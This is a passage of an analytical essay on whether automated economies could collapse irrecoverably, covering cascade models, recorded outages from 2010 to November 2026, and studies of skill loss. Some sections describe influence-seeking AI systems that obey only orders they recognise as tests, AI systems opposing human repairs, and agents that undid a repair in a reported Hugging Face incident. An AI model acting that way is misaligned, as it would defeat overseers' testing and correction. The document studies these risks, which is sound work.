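In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI agents manage homes, factories and trading. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and false images and messages have become so common that people no longer know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The models support some of the later steps in the scenario much better than others.

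| Step in the scenario | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds on three continents at once | Assumed |
| Blackouts spread across each continent | Follows from Buldyrev and colleagues' model if power and communications depend heavily on each other and the initial damage is large enough |
| Financial markets collapse | Follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' model if the losses exceed the spare funds, which is assumed |
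| Small errors in AI systems grow in the unusual conditions and disrupt hospitals and communications | Assumed; this is the same mechanism as in the storm example |
| Distrust and hardship turn into riots | Watts's model shows how riots could spread, but the scenario has to assume that enough people are ready to join |
| Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts become wars | Assumed |
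| Civilisation never recovers | Assumed |

The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, that the attack is more than a small local shock. It therefore doesn't need the models' most striking result, that a small failure can sometimes bring down a whole network. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough members of a network fail at the start, a large cascade will follow whatever the threshold is. It is harder to determine how likely such an attack is, and none of the models can be used to estimate that.

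The scenario's divided world economy counts against a worldwide collapse. By 2040, it has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and financial systems. Kasirzadeh presents this split as a source of instability, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, weak links between groups of banks protect one group from a large shock to the other. Simultaneous attacks on three continents get around this protection, but a crisis that began inside one bloc might stay there.

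The step from collapse to permanent collapse has the least support. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. In a footnote, Grey and Segerie cite earlier work arguing that civilisation is extremely unlikely to collapse permanently. The three models can't settle this because none of them includes recovery. In Watts's model, for example, a failed member can never work again, as *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* explains.

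### Whether economies would adapt in time

Many local failures in a real economy never spread because people respond to them. Firms find other suppliers, banks borrow from central banks, engineers restart power stations by hand, and people share generators. If a firm can replace a failed supplier before its stocks run out, the failure doesn't spread through that firm. Watts's model and the two others leave out most of these responses, since their networks keep the same links throughout, apart from those that failures remove. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* studies a version in which the links can change during a cascade.

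Some evidence also suggests that spread does not usually start from a single trigger. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes real cases of products or behavior spreading through whole populations. Thresholds mattered in these cases, but the spread did not follow Watts's pattern, in which one small disturbance sets off an instant cascade. These cases concern what people choose to adopt, so they are only indirect evidence about failing machinery.

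How much adaptation helps depends on how fast it is compared with the spread of failures. Suppose each failed system causes one new failure every two hours until someone repairs it. If a repair takes an hour, each failure causes half a new one on average, and a typical chain ends after about two failures. If a repair takes four hours, each failure causes two more on average, and the cascade grows. Automation could also make a cascade grow by speeding up the links between systems. If a failed system caused a new failure every 15 minutes, even one-hour repairs would be much too slow to stop the spread.

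The objection is therefore strong for today's economy, in which people still do much of the work and can improvise, but weaker for the one Christiano imagined. Spare stocks and staff cost money, so competition tends to remove them during the erosion. Automated systems would also do the rerouting, and they might be just as far outside their training as the systems that had failed. In the storm example, the rerouting itself set off the fraud filter. But AI could speed up repairs as well as failures, and a system trained on thousands of simulated disasters might cope with a real one better than people would. The models give no reason to expect failures to outpace repairs.

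The simulations that Kasirzadeh calls for could test more directly how one failure spreads if they used real AI agents. Ross and colleagues' simulated market tested a common cause of failure more than a cascade, because the false commentary reached every AI trader at once. A better test would give different agents control of simulated deliveries, payments and power, then disrupt only one of them.

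Researchers could repeat this hundreds of times, varying the amount of spare stock and the delays between the agents' decisions. If the agents recovered from nearly all the disruptions until the slack fell below some level, and then suddenly failed together, that would support the story of slow erosion and abrupt collapse. If the damage grew steadily as the slack shrank, partial failure would look more likely than total collapse. The researchers should also run the test with simple fixed rules in place of the agents, to find out whether any threshold came from the AI systems or from the design of the simulated economy.

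## What recorded failures of automated systems show

No economy run by AI has failed yet, but other large automated systems have, and the records of those failures show what people needed to restore them. Three cases are especially useful: the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, a faulty security update in July 2024, and a run of outages in November 2026. As far as anyone has established, ordinary software and equipment failed in all three, so we can learn more from them about economy-wide failure than about joint defection.

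### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

That September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. According to the report, share prices were already falling that day because of fears about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's E-Mini trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale this large before, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

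Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program responded to the extra trading by selling faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

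At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms' trading programs had paused because prices were moving too fast for the firms to trust their data. With few buyers left, some shares sold at placeholder prices, as low as one cent, that nobody had expected to use. Staff at the firms checked their data and decided whether it was safe to resume, and by about 3 pm most shares were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

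The firms traded in the same market, so each one's trades changed the prices the others saw. They also had similar safeguards. Pausing was sensible for any one firm, but it left the others with fewer buyers.

The SEC and CFTC's account turned out to be incomplete. In 2015, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders.

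### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' computers a file that Falcon would use to recognise a kind of attack. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file required 21 pieces of information but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place.

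Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. None of them passed the fault to another, so this was a common-cause failure with almost no cascade between machines. The US Congressional Research Service, cited by Business Standard, noted that this was less than 1% of Windows computers. That number was a poor guide to the disruption because the crashed computers included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world.

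CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. But many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. Sometimes they had to find a recovery key first because the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

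In the meantime, people relied on computers that didn't run Falcon and on doing things by hand. JPMorgan Chase's branches stayed open, and where computers had failed, tellers could still handle transactions manually, according to Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement*.

### Six days in November 2026

The third case is a series of failures that began with Microsoft's email and office services on Thursday 12 November. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on the servers that direct traffic to these services. The fix contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain kinds of heavy traffic. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months, and Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage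 and Reveals Three Factors* reports.

About 15 hours before the Outlook outage, traffic from Microsoft's meeting service, Teams, switched to the servers that also handled email. The switch was a routine precaution, but it increased the load on those servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was offline for an unrelated reason. When US traffic peaked, some servers froze. An automatic system sent their work to the remaining servers, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. A mechanism meant to contain the failure didn't work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

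Engineers couldn't just switch the servers back on, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they froze again. Their usual tools also couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how they took each server out of service, restarted it, installed a correction, restarted it again and returned it to use. The main disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft extended the time its system would keep trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours, and found that no business email was permanently lost.

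On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Older equipment became unstable as the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

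L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. Flights resumed at 8:15 pm Eastern time, less than five hours after the trouble began. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. Controllers and pilots landed them using the radio and radar that still worked, as Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports. Airlines then spent much of the weekend getting planes and crews back into position and cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

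The organisations involved still disagree about the cause. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, "forced it through". Bedford said this caused a flood of messages that started on the backup copper line. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new routers, said they had worked as configured.

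WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* calls the FAA's findings preliminary, while Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* describes the analysis as complete. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network.

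Bedford also mentioned a similar router failure in November 2009, which didn't ground flights nationwide but led to new procedures for making changes safely. He told Congress he didn't think those procedures had been effective. This supports the worry that people may repair a small failure without preventing a larger one. The failed installation in October was another missed chance, because nobody found the fault in the line before the technician tried again.

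On Monday 16 November, a software bug slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase. Customers of other banks had delays too, but JPMorgan said this happened only when they were dealing with it, and that the problem was "not a systemic issue", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official traced the fault to a software release that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Transactions were normal again by evening, but JPMorgan hasn't published a detailed account of what stopped the problem. The delays crossed from one bank to another, but US Bank said its own systems hadn't been directly affected, so this was at most a limited cascade.

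Three more organisations had disruptions the next day. Apple's music, app and customer-support services failed after an internal update. Marriott reported a technical issue that made it hard to sign in to its website and app. At the National Security Agency (NSA), an internal network for classified information went offline during what it called "scheduled routine maintenance". The NSA said its most important work continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). It closed its campus to most staff that night, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*.

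### Whether one pressure lay behind the November outages

Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that the US government said there was "zero" indication of an attack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, suggested that several failures came close together because many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time, and some systems don't restart properly afterwards.

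A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw, often one that attackers could exploit. AI has made it much faster to find these flaws. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 of them in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Because attackers have similar AI tools, organisations feel pressure to install fixes quickly. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that an AI model called Mythos had exposed (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

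If this explains the outages, their common cause was pressure to change many systems quickly. A bank and an intelligence agency could install unrelated patches on unconnected systems and both have outages in the same week, because both had cut their testing short. The AI that found the flaws might have worked correctly. The organisations wouldn't need to run the same AI model, and one organisation's failure wouldn't have to cause another's, as it does in the cascades described in the previous section.

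Suppose 100 organisations each install ten patches a month, and each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. On average, they have one outage a month between them. Then AI finds so many flaws that each organisation has to install 100 patches a month, and shorter testing raises the risk to 1 in 500. They now average about 20 outages a month. These outages would look connected, and they would share a cause, because every organisation is installing more patches with less testing. But if each patch succeeds or fails independently and the patches are spread evenly over the month, the chance of ten or more outages on a given day is still less than 1 in 100 million.

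Scattered outages are much less dangerous than the shared fault discussed earlier, which could stop 100 systems at once. But systems could still fail together if everyone installs the same faulty patch, as CrowdStrike's customers did, or if organisations wait too long to patch a flaw they share, because an attacker could then exploit it everywhere on the same day. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that patching is like closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. By accepting scattered outages now, organisations may avoid a worse failure that hits them all at once.

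The evidence for the patching explanation is strongest at the NSA. AI had helped to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October, the NSA and two other agencies told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline. Clayton said publicly that some systems hadn't restarted as expected after these patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. Multiple sources also told CBS News that PHP patching had caused the outage (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The NSA's statement mentions only maintenance, which is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

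The case is weaker for the banks. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed patches were to blame, but Stanciuc notes that her own outlet hadn't verified this. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banking outages. Both accounts could come from the same briefings. JPMorgan has blamed a software bug but hasn't said whether the release containing it was a security patch.

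Microsoft's outage fits the explanation less well. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was finding flaws so fast that Microsoft had to release fixes without its usual careful testing. But the July fix rolled out over several weeks, unlike an emergency patch, and Microsoft hasn't said what it was for. The defect also lay dormant until November, so a rush that month couldn't have introduced it.

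The FAA outage is evidence against the explanation. L3Harris was replacing an old copper line that was due to be discontinued. The routers it was replacing dated from 2001 and should have been gone by 2006, according to The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. We could cover the FAA by widening the explanation to say that all these organisations were changing their systems, as Clayton did, but we would learn little about AI from it, because organisations are always changing their systems and changes often cause outages.

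| Outage | Cause given by the organisation | Evidence that urgent patching of AI-found flaws was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defect in a July fix, extra traffic and reduced capacity | Weak; purpose of the fix unknown |
| FAA | Bad router installation on a faulty line; the contractor disputes this | Evidence against it |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Unnamed sources and a senator's spokesperson |
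| Apple | Internal update | None beyond the timing |
| Marriott | Technical issue | None beyond the timing |
| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Strong; Clayton and several unnamed sources |

Outside experts disagreed about whether the failures were a coincidence. The *Los Angeles Times* article *‘It’s not fine’* includes the views of three of them. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said that so many failures were statistically improbable as a coincidence. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all of them but couldn't rule it out. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that didn't know the cause could be sure it wasn't an attack. But Liz Fong-Jones, a specialist in software reliability, saw very little in common between the incidents. The security technologist Bruce Schneier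 warned that people see patterns in everything, as Walker reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026).

Data from Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, give some support to both sides. The site received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in any week for a year, but it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Even if all three had happened in that week, coincidence wouldn't be improbable. If major outages arrive at random at the typical rate, about 11% of weeks, or six a year, would contain three or more.

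That calculation leaves out the failures on 17 November and smaller ones such as Marriott's. Nobody seems to have published a usual rate for all these kinds of failure combined, and Marlin's claim can't be tested without one. News reports are also a biased sample, because after a dramatic week journalists look for other outages and connect incidents they might have ignored in an ordinary month. A better test would compare organisations that patched heavily in October and November with similar ones that didn't, and count outages in both groups.

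If hasty patching is to blame for the recent outages, some of the haste may be unnecessary. A security researcher quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) said attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of the 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026. Nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, but most patches could probably wait a few more days for testing.

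### What recovery depended on

Four of these failures have detailed enough public accounts to compare.

| Failure | What was shared | What ended it | Time to recover | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | One market and similar safeguards | A five-second pause, then traders returning | About 15 minutes | Staff able to check data and cancel trades |
| CrowdStrike | The same faulty file | Deleting the file, often by hand | About ten days for 99% of machines | Unaffected computers and manual service |
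| Microsoft | The same defect and a shared pool of traffic | Removing the July change and restarting servers | About 24 hours | Telephones and other services |
| FAA | One communications network | Blocking traffic from two sites | Under five hours, but days for airlines | Some radio and radar, with trained controllers and pilots |

The 2010 crash was the fastest of the four and also the quickest to reverse. Prices rose even while the fund's program was still selling. A market can recover this quickly because a wrong price leaves nothing physical to repair, and because people can agree to cancel trades.

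In 2024, withdrawing the faulty file after 78 minutes was not enough, because the affected computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive a fix. Microsoft's servers were also harder to restart than to keep running, because a backlog had built up while they were down. People had to reduce the load below its usual level before the system could return to normal, which is similar to hysteresis. Even after two sources said the NSA's network was working again, the agency kept staggering staff arrivals, possibly out of concern that the network couldn't handle everyone signing on at once.

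In several cases, redundancy helped spread the failure. Microsoft's spare route brought Teams traffic to servers that couldn't handle it, and the FAA's backup copper line carried the first flood of messages. The fallbacks that worked best were less closely connected to the systems that failed. A police force without email could still answer the telephone, and a bank teller could write down a transaction.

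People also knew how to use these alternatives. Pilots and controllers could land thousands of aircraft with reduced equipment because doing so was close to their ordinary work. If AI systems had done that work for ten years, the same radios might have been much less useful. Outage drills could test this, which none of the official accounts does directly.

None of the failures caused a lasting partial loss of function. Most services returned nearly to normal within hours or days, although some CrowdStrike customers took longer. These recoveries are weak evidence that a partly disabled society would also recover, because the rest of the economy was still working. CrowdStrike's customers could call technicians who still had food, electricity and telephones, and could buy replacement parts. In an economy-wide failure, technicians would depend on the systems they were trying to repair.

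None of the failed systems resisted correction, either. The fund's selling program didn't bypass the exchange's pause, and Microsoft's servers didn't evade the engineers restarting them. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, by contrast, AI agents replaced the message board that a repair had erased. Recovery might be much harder if systems kept undoing people's repairs.

We also can't reliably estimate the risk of permanent collapse by counting recoveries. The three cases contain eight failures, counting each of the six November outages in the table separately, and people recovered from all eight. Even if these were a random sample of comparable failures and 31% of such failures were unrecoverable, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing eight recoveries. But the sample isn't random, because nobody would be writing reports if a failure had permanently ended civilisation. The historical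 record would therefore contain no such failure whether the risk was high or low.

Investigators could learn more by measuring how close each failure came to being unrecoverable. They could simulate the FAA router fault with fewer working radios, or with controllers less practiced at working without full radar. They could also calculate how many servers Microsoft's engineers would have had to keep offline if twice as much traffic had been waiting. These tests would show whether small losses of spare capacity slow recovery a little or suddenly prevent it.

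## When recovery stops being possible

The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer restore control or function, whether or not anyone notices. A society can pass it in two ways. People may no longer have the skills, staff, manual procedures or spare parts to restore what failed. Or they may have the means, but something capable opposes them.

A lack of means or opposition can prevent recovery. Suppose the software that controls a city's water pumps fails. The city lacks the means if nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand and the factory that makes the valves has stopped too. It faces opposition if the engineers know exactly what to do but the software keeps locking them out. Engineers who lack the means can experiment and keep whatever progress they make, while those who face opposition may have theirs undone as they work.

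In *What failure looks like*, Christiano claimed that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain after the crash. Their opposition could keep people from regaining control even if every power station were repaired. He thought many people would probably sympathise with the AI systems, so some of the opposition could be human. In the comments, Carl Shulman described a military version of the scenario, in which every effective army is robotic and people could not win even if they were united.

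When people lack the means to recover, they have to regain them before supplies run out. A city with three days of water can recover by itself if its engineers need two days to learn how to run the pumps, but if they need two weeks, it has to bring in water from elsewhere. A loss that one city could survive might therefore be unrecoverable if every city suffered it at once, because there may be no water to bring in.

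### Why the point may pass unnoticed

People find out whether they can still do something only when they try. Suppose a power company has 20 employees who can restart its grid by hand after a total blackout, and a restart takes eight of them. Automation leaves them little to do on ordinary days, so the company doesn't replace the two who retire each year. After seven years it has six, too few for a restart. If total blackouts happen at random about once in 15 years, there is a 72% chance that the next five years will pass without one.

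The company loses its ability to restart the grid in year 7, but it can still recover it because the six who remain could train others. The last of them retires in year 10. If the company has no other source of training, that is its point of no return, though nothing visible happens that day. The blackout that reveals the problem might come in year 12 or year 30.

Bank failures show the same gap between loss and discovery. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and its loans have slowly fallen in value from 110 to 90. It can't repay everyone, but few people want their money on a normal day, so it can keep paying them for years. Its customers discover the loss when many of them try to withdraw at once. In this case the loss came before the rush, but a rush can also ruin a bank whose loans are still worth 110, if the bank has to sell them in a hurry for 80.

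The first bank's failure is an *abrupt discovery* and the second's is an *abrupt event*. The difference is what a test shortly beforehand would have shown. An auditor who visited the week before would have found the first bank already insolvent and the second one sound.

Christiano's example of military leaders who find that an order is ignored could describe either a sudden loss of control or the discovery of an earlier one. His wording suggests a discovery, since the leaders learn that "despite their nominal authority" they don't control their institutions. They may have lost control years earlier and since then given only orders that the systems had no reason to refuse. But if the systems were obeying because obedience gained them influence, they might have carried out the same order a month before, and the change would have been abrupt. The leaders would have the same experience in both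 cases, so their shock is poor evidence that anything changed suddenly.

The difference affects how well testing works as prevention. The power company could have found its problem in year seven by holding a drill, because the staff shortage would have shown up there too. Military leaders could also test their systems with unexpected orders, which would expose broken equipment or a confused chain of command. But such tests would not reliably expose an influence-seeking system, because it has a strong reason to obey any order it recognises as a test.

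### What happens to skills when people rely on AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

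Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed, that the number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking.

The first two objections are weaker than they seem. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after, and doctors find more adenomas in men, so this difference should have raised the later detection rate. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop about as large as the one in the main result, though chance could more easily explain it. The missing inspection times are a more serious gap, because hurried doctors could find fewer growths without having lost skill. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

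The Polish doctors also still had AI for their other examinations, so the study can't show what happens when people lose it altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

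| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' unassisted work during the period they use it, and that the effect may fade once they stop. This remains a guess, because neither study followed the same doctors through a loss and a recovery.

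The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance. AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, and some may have been reluctant to use it, so they may not have come to depend on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about five percentage points in this group. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but they also gained well over a year of practice during the study, which could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after doctors began using AI.

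People can also fail to use a skill they still have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening specialists examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The experiment was small and included more AI errors than usual, but it suggests that someone who works alongside an AI system may be a poor backup for it, even if their skills are intact.

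Randomised experiments isolate the effect of AI better, but they cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 11 fraction problems and let about half the participants use GPT-5. Everyone then tried three more problems without AI. Those who'd had AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints got 76%, although participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

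The session took about 15 minutes, and people don't forget fractions that quickly. A likelier explanation is that the other group had just practised on 11 problems. Liu and colleagues also think that instant answers make people less willing to struggle. But their participants had little reason to struggle anyway, because their pay didn't depend on their answers, and an engineer in a blackout would probably try harder.

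Missed practice may matter more than forgetting. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, the loss of an existing skill, from *never-skilling*, in which a person doesn't learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied never-skilling by having software developers learn a new programming library with or without AI. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that the 52 participants were novices, and that those with AI ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, without working significantly faster. The AI group scored 17% lower on a later test, according to *Agents That Teach* (2026).

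A doctor whose skills are rusty can practise or learn from a colleague. If a whole generation never learns those skills, eventually there are no colleagues to learn from, as at the power company in year ten. None of these studies examined anything close to that situation, because all of them took place among people who had learned to work without AI.

Italy came closest to a sudden nationwide withdrawal of AI when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the quantity and quality of Italian developers' work showed no significant overall change, and that less experienced developers did better. But ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, so developers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it,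 and the same ban today would be a much harder test.

How fast people lose a skill probably depends on the skill. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates that differed by a factor of about 25, with pilots' physical skills fading slowly and exam knowledge fading quickly. One of the rates comes from the disputed Polish study. If the pattern holds, people might remember how to operate a pump by hand long after they forget how to work out why it stopped.

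There is fair evidence that people do somewhat worse without AI soon after using it, but very little evidence about whether the loss lasts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did not reduce skill. A drop in detection from 28% to 22% could lead to deaths, but doctors with the lower rate can still do colonoscopies. To find out whether a profession was nearing the point where it could not recover its skills, researchers would have to measure how many people could still do the work unaided, how many could teach it, and how long retraining would take.

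### AI agents as first responders to software outages

Software companies usually keep engineers on call to deal with outages at any hour. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on his proposal, argues that AI agents should respond first. They would investigate each problem, fix what they could, and wake an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some companies will do this and that it will work in many cases.

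Tane assumes that agents will recognise when an outage is too complicated for them and call someone. Hochstein worries that they may instead try repairs that make things worse. Engineers would then arrive late and have to work out both the original fault and what the agents did to it. They might even have to fight agents that keep repeating failed repairs. Hochstein cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect.

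In this case, the agents would oppose recovery without any hidden aim, since they would be trying to help. Their opposition should be easier to overcome than that of an influence-seeking system, provided the engineers can still switch the agents off. Switching them off may be difficult if they control the tools the engineers need.

Hochstein is mainly concerned with the outage itself, but giving agents the easier outages could also reduce engineers' practice. Suppose ten engineers share 100 outages a year, so each handles ten. If agents take over the 95 easiest, each engineer handles one every two years, always a hard one. Tane could reply that an engineer with a good summary of the evidence needs less practice, and that routine outages teach little about rare ones. Neither side offers data. Companies that adopt agents could provide some by comparing how long engineers take to fix similar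 hard outages before the change and two years after it.

### Whether past recoveries are reassuring

Past societies have recovered from collapse. Kasirzadeh responded to this objection by arguing that the modern world is more interconnected. The strength of that response depends on what those societies needed to recover.

Some societies needed outsiders to recover. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. They regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. If a collapse spread everywhere, no outsiders would be left to help. Interconnection could therefore slow recovery.

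But recovery could still happen, even if slowly. If a collapse killed 99% of people, about 80 million would survive. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its present size in about 460 years. The collapse would be the worst disaster in history, but it wouldn't be permanent. Interconnection alone doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild.

The loss of skills and tools gives Kasirzadeh a better argument. After the Black Death, the survivors still knew how to farm and build, and their fields and tools were intact. People who had relied on automated farms for several generations might have neither the knowledge nor the equipment. They would also have to feed far more people. The world had about a billion inhabitants in 1800, before modern farming, and now has more than eight billion.

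Even so, the erosion would have to reach almost everywhere to make recovery impossible. Hundreds of millions of people still live on small farms, many with little machinery, and they could feed themselves and teach others. Survivors would also have books and large amounts of refined metal, which the first farmers lacked. A lack of means to recover looks much more likely to cause a long and terrible setback than a permanent one.

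These precedents are much less informative about a crash after which capable opponents remain. Conquest is a closer comparison. Spanish forces and their many local allies destroyed the Aztec state in 1521, and nobody restored it, although its people survived and had recovered from famines before. The conquerors stayed and used their position to keep control.

Unlike the conquerors, AI systems need electricity, working computers and replacement chips. A crash severe enough to leave people unable to recover might disable the systems too. For Christiano's version to be permanent, the systems would have to keep enough power stations, factories and robots to maintain themselves, or persuade or force people to maintain them. This is easier to imagine if control changes hands with little destruction, as when an army ignores an order, than if the whole economy stops.

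## Whether partial outcomes can last

If a society survives a crash but then neither recovers nor declines further, it is in an intermediate outcome, where people have lost much, but not nearly all, of their control or prospects. For example, people might keep a reduced but secure share of control, such as a tenth of the world's land and energy under laws that AI systems respect. AI systems might run some countries while people still run others. Or a damaged society might keep functioning, with shorter lives and less trade than before and no way to regain its former wealth.

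If people owned their tenth of the world only on paper, without being able to direct how it was used, they would already have lost it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described a rich person in this position, who has plenty of money on paper but whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

An intermediate outcome is *stable* if it recovers from shocks, and *metastable* if it lasts for a time but a large enough shock would end it.

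| Intermediate outcome | Stable if | Metastable if |
|---|---|---|
| People keep a secure share of control | When someone seizes part of the share, courts or other powers restore it | Nobody seizes the share only because it isn't yet worth the trouble |
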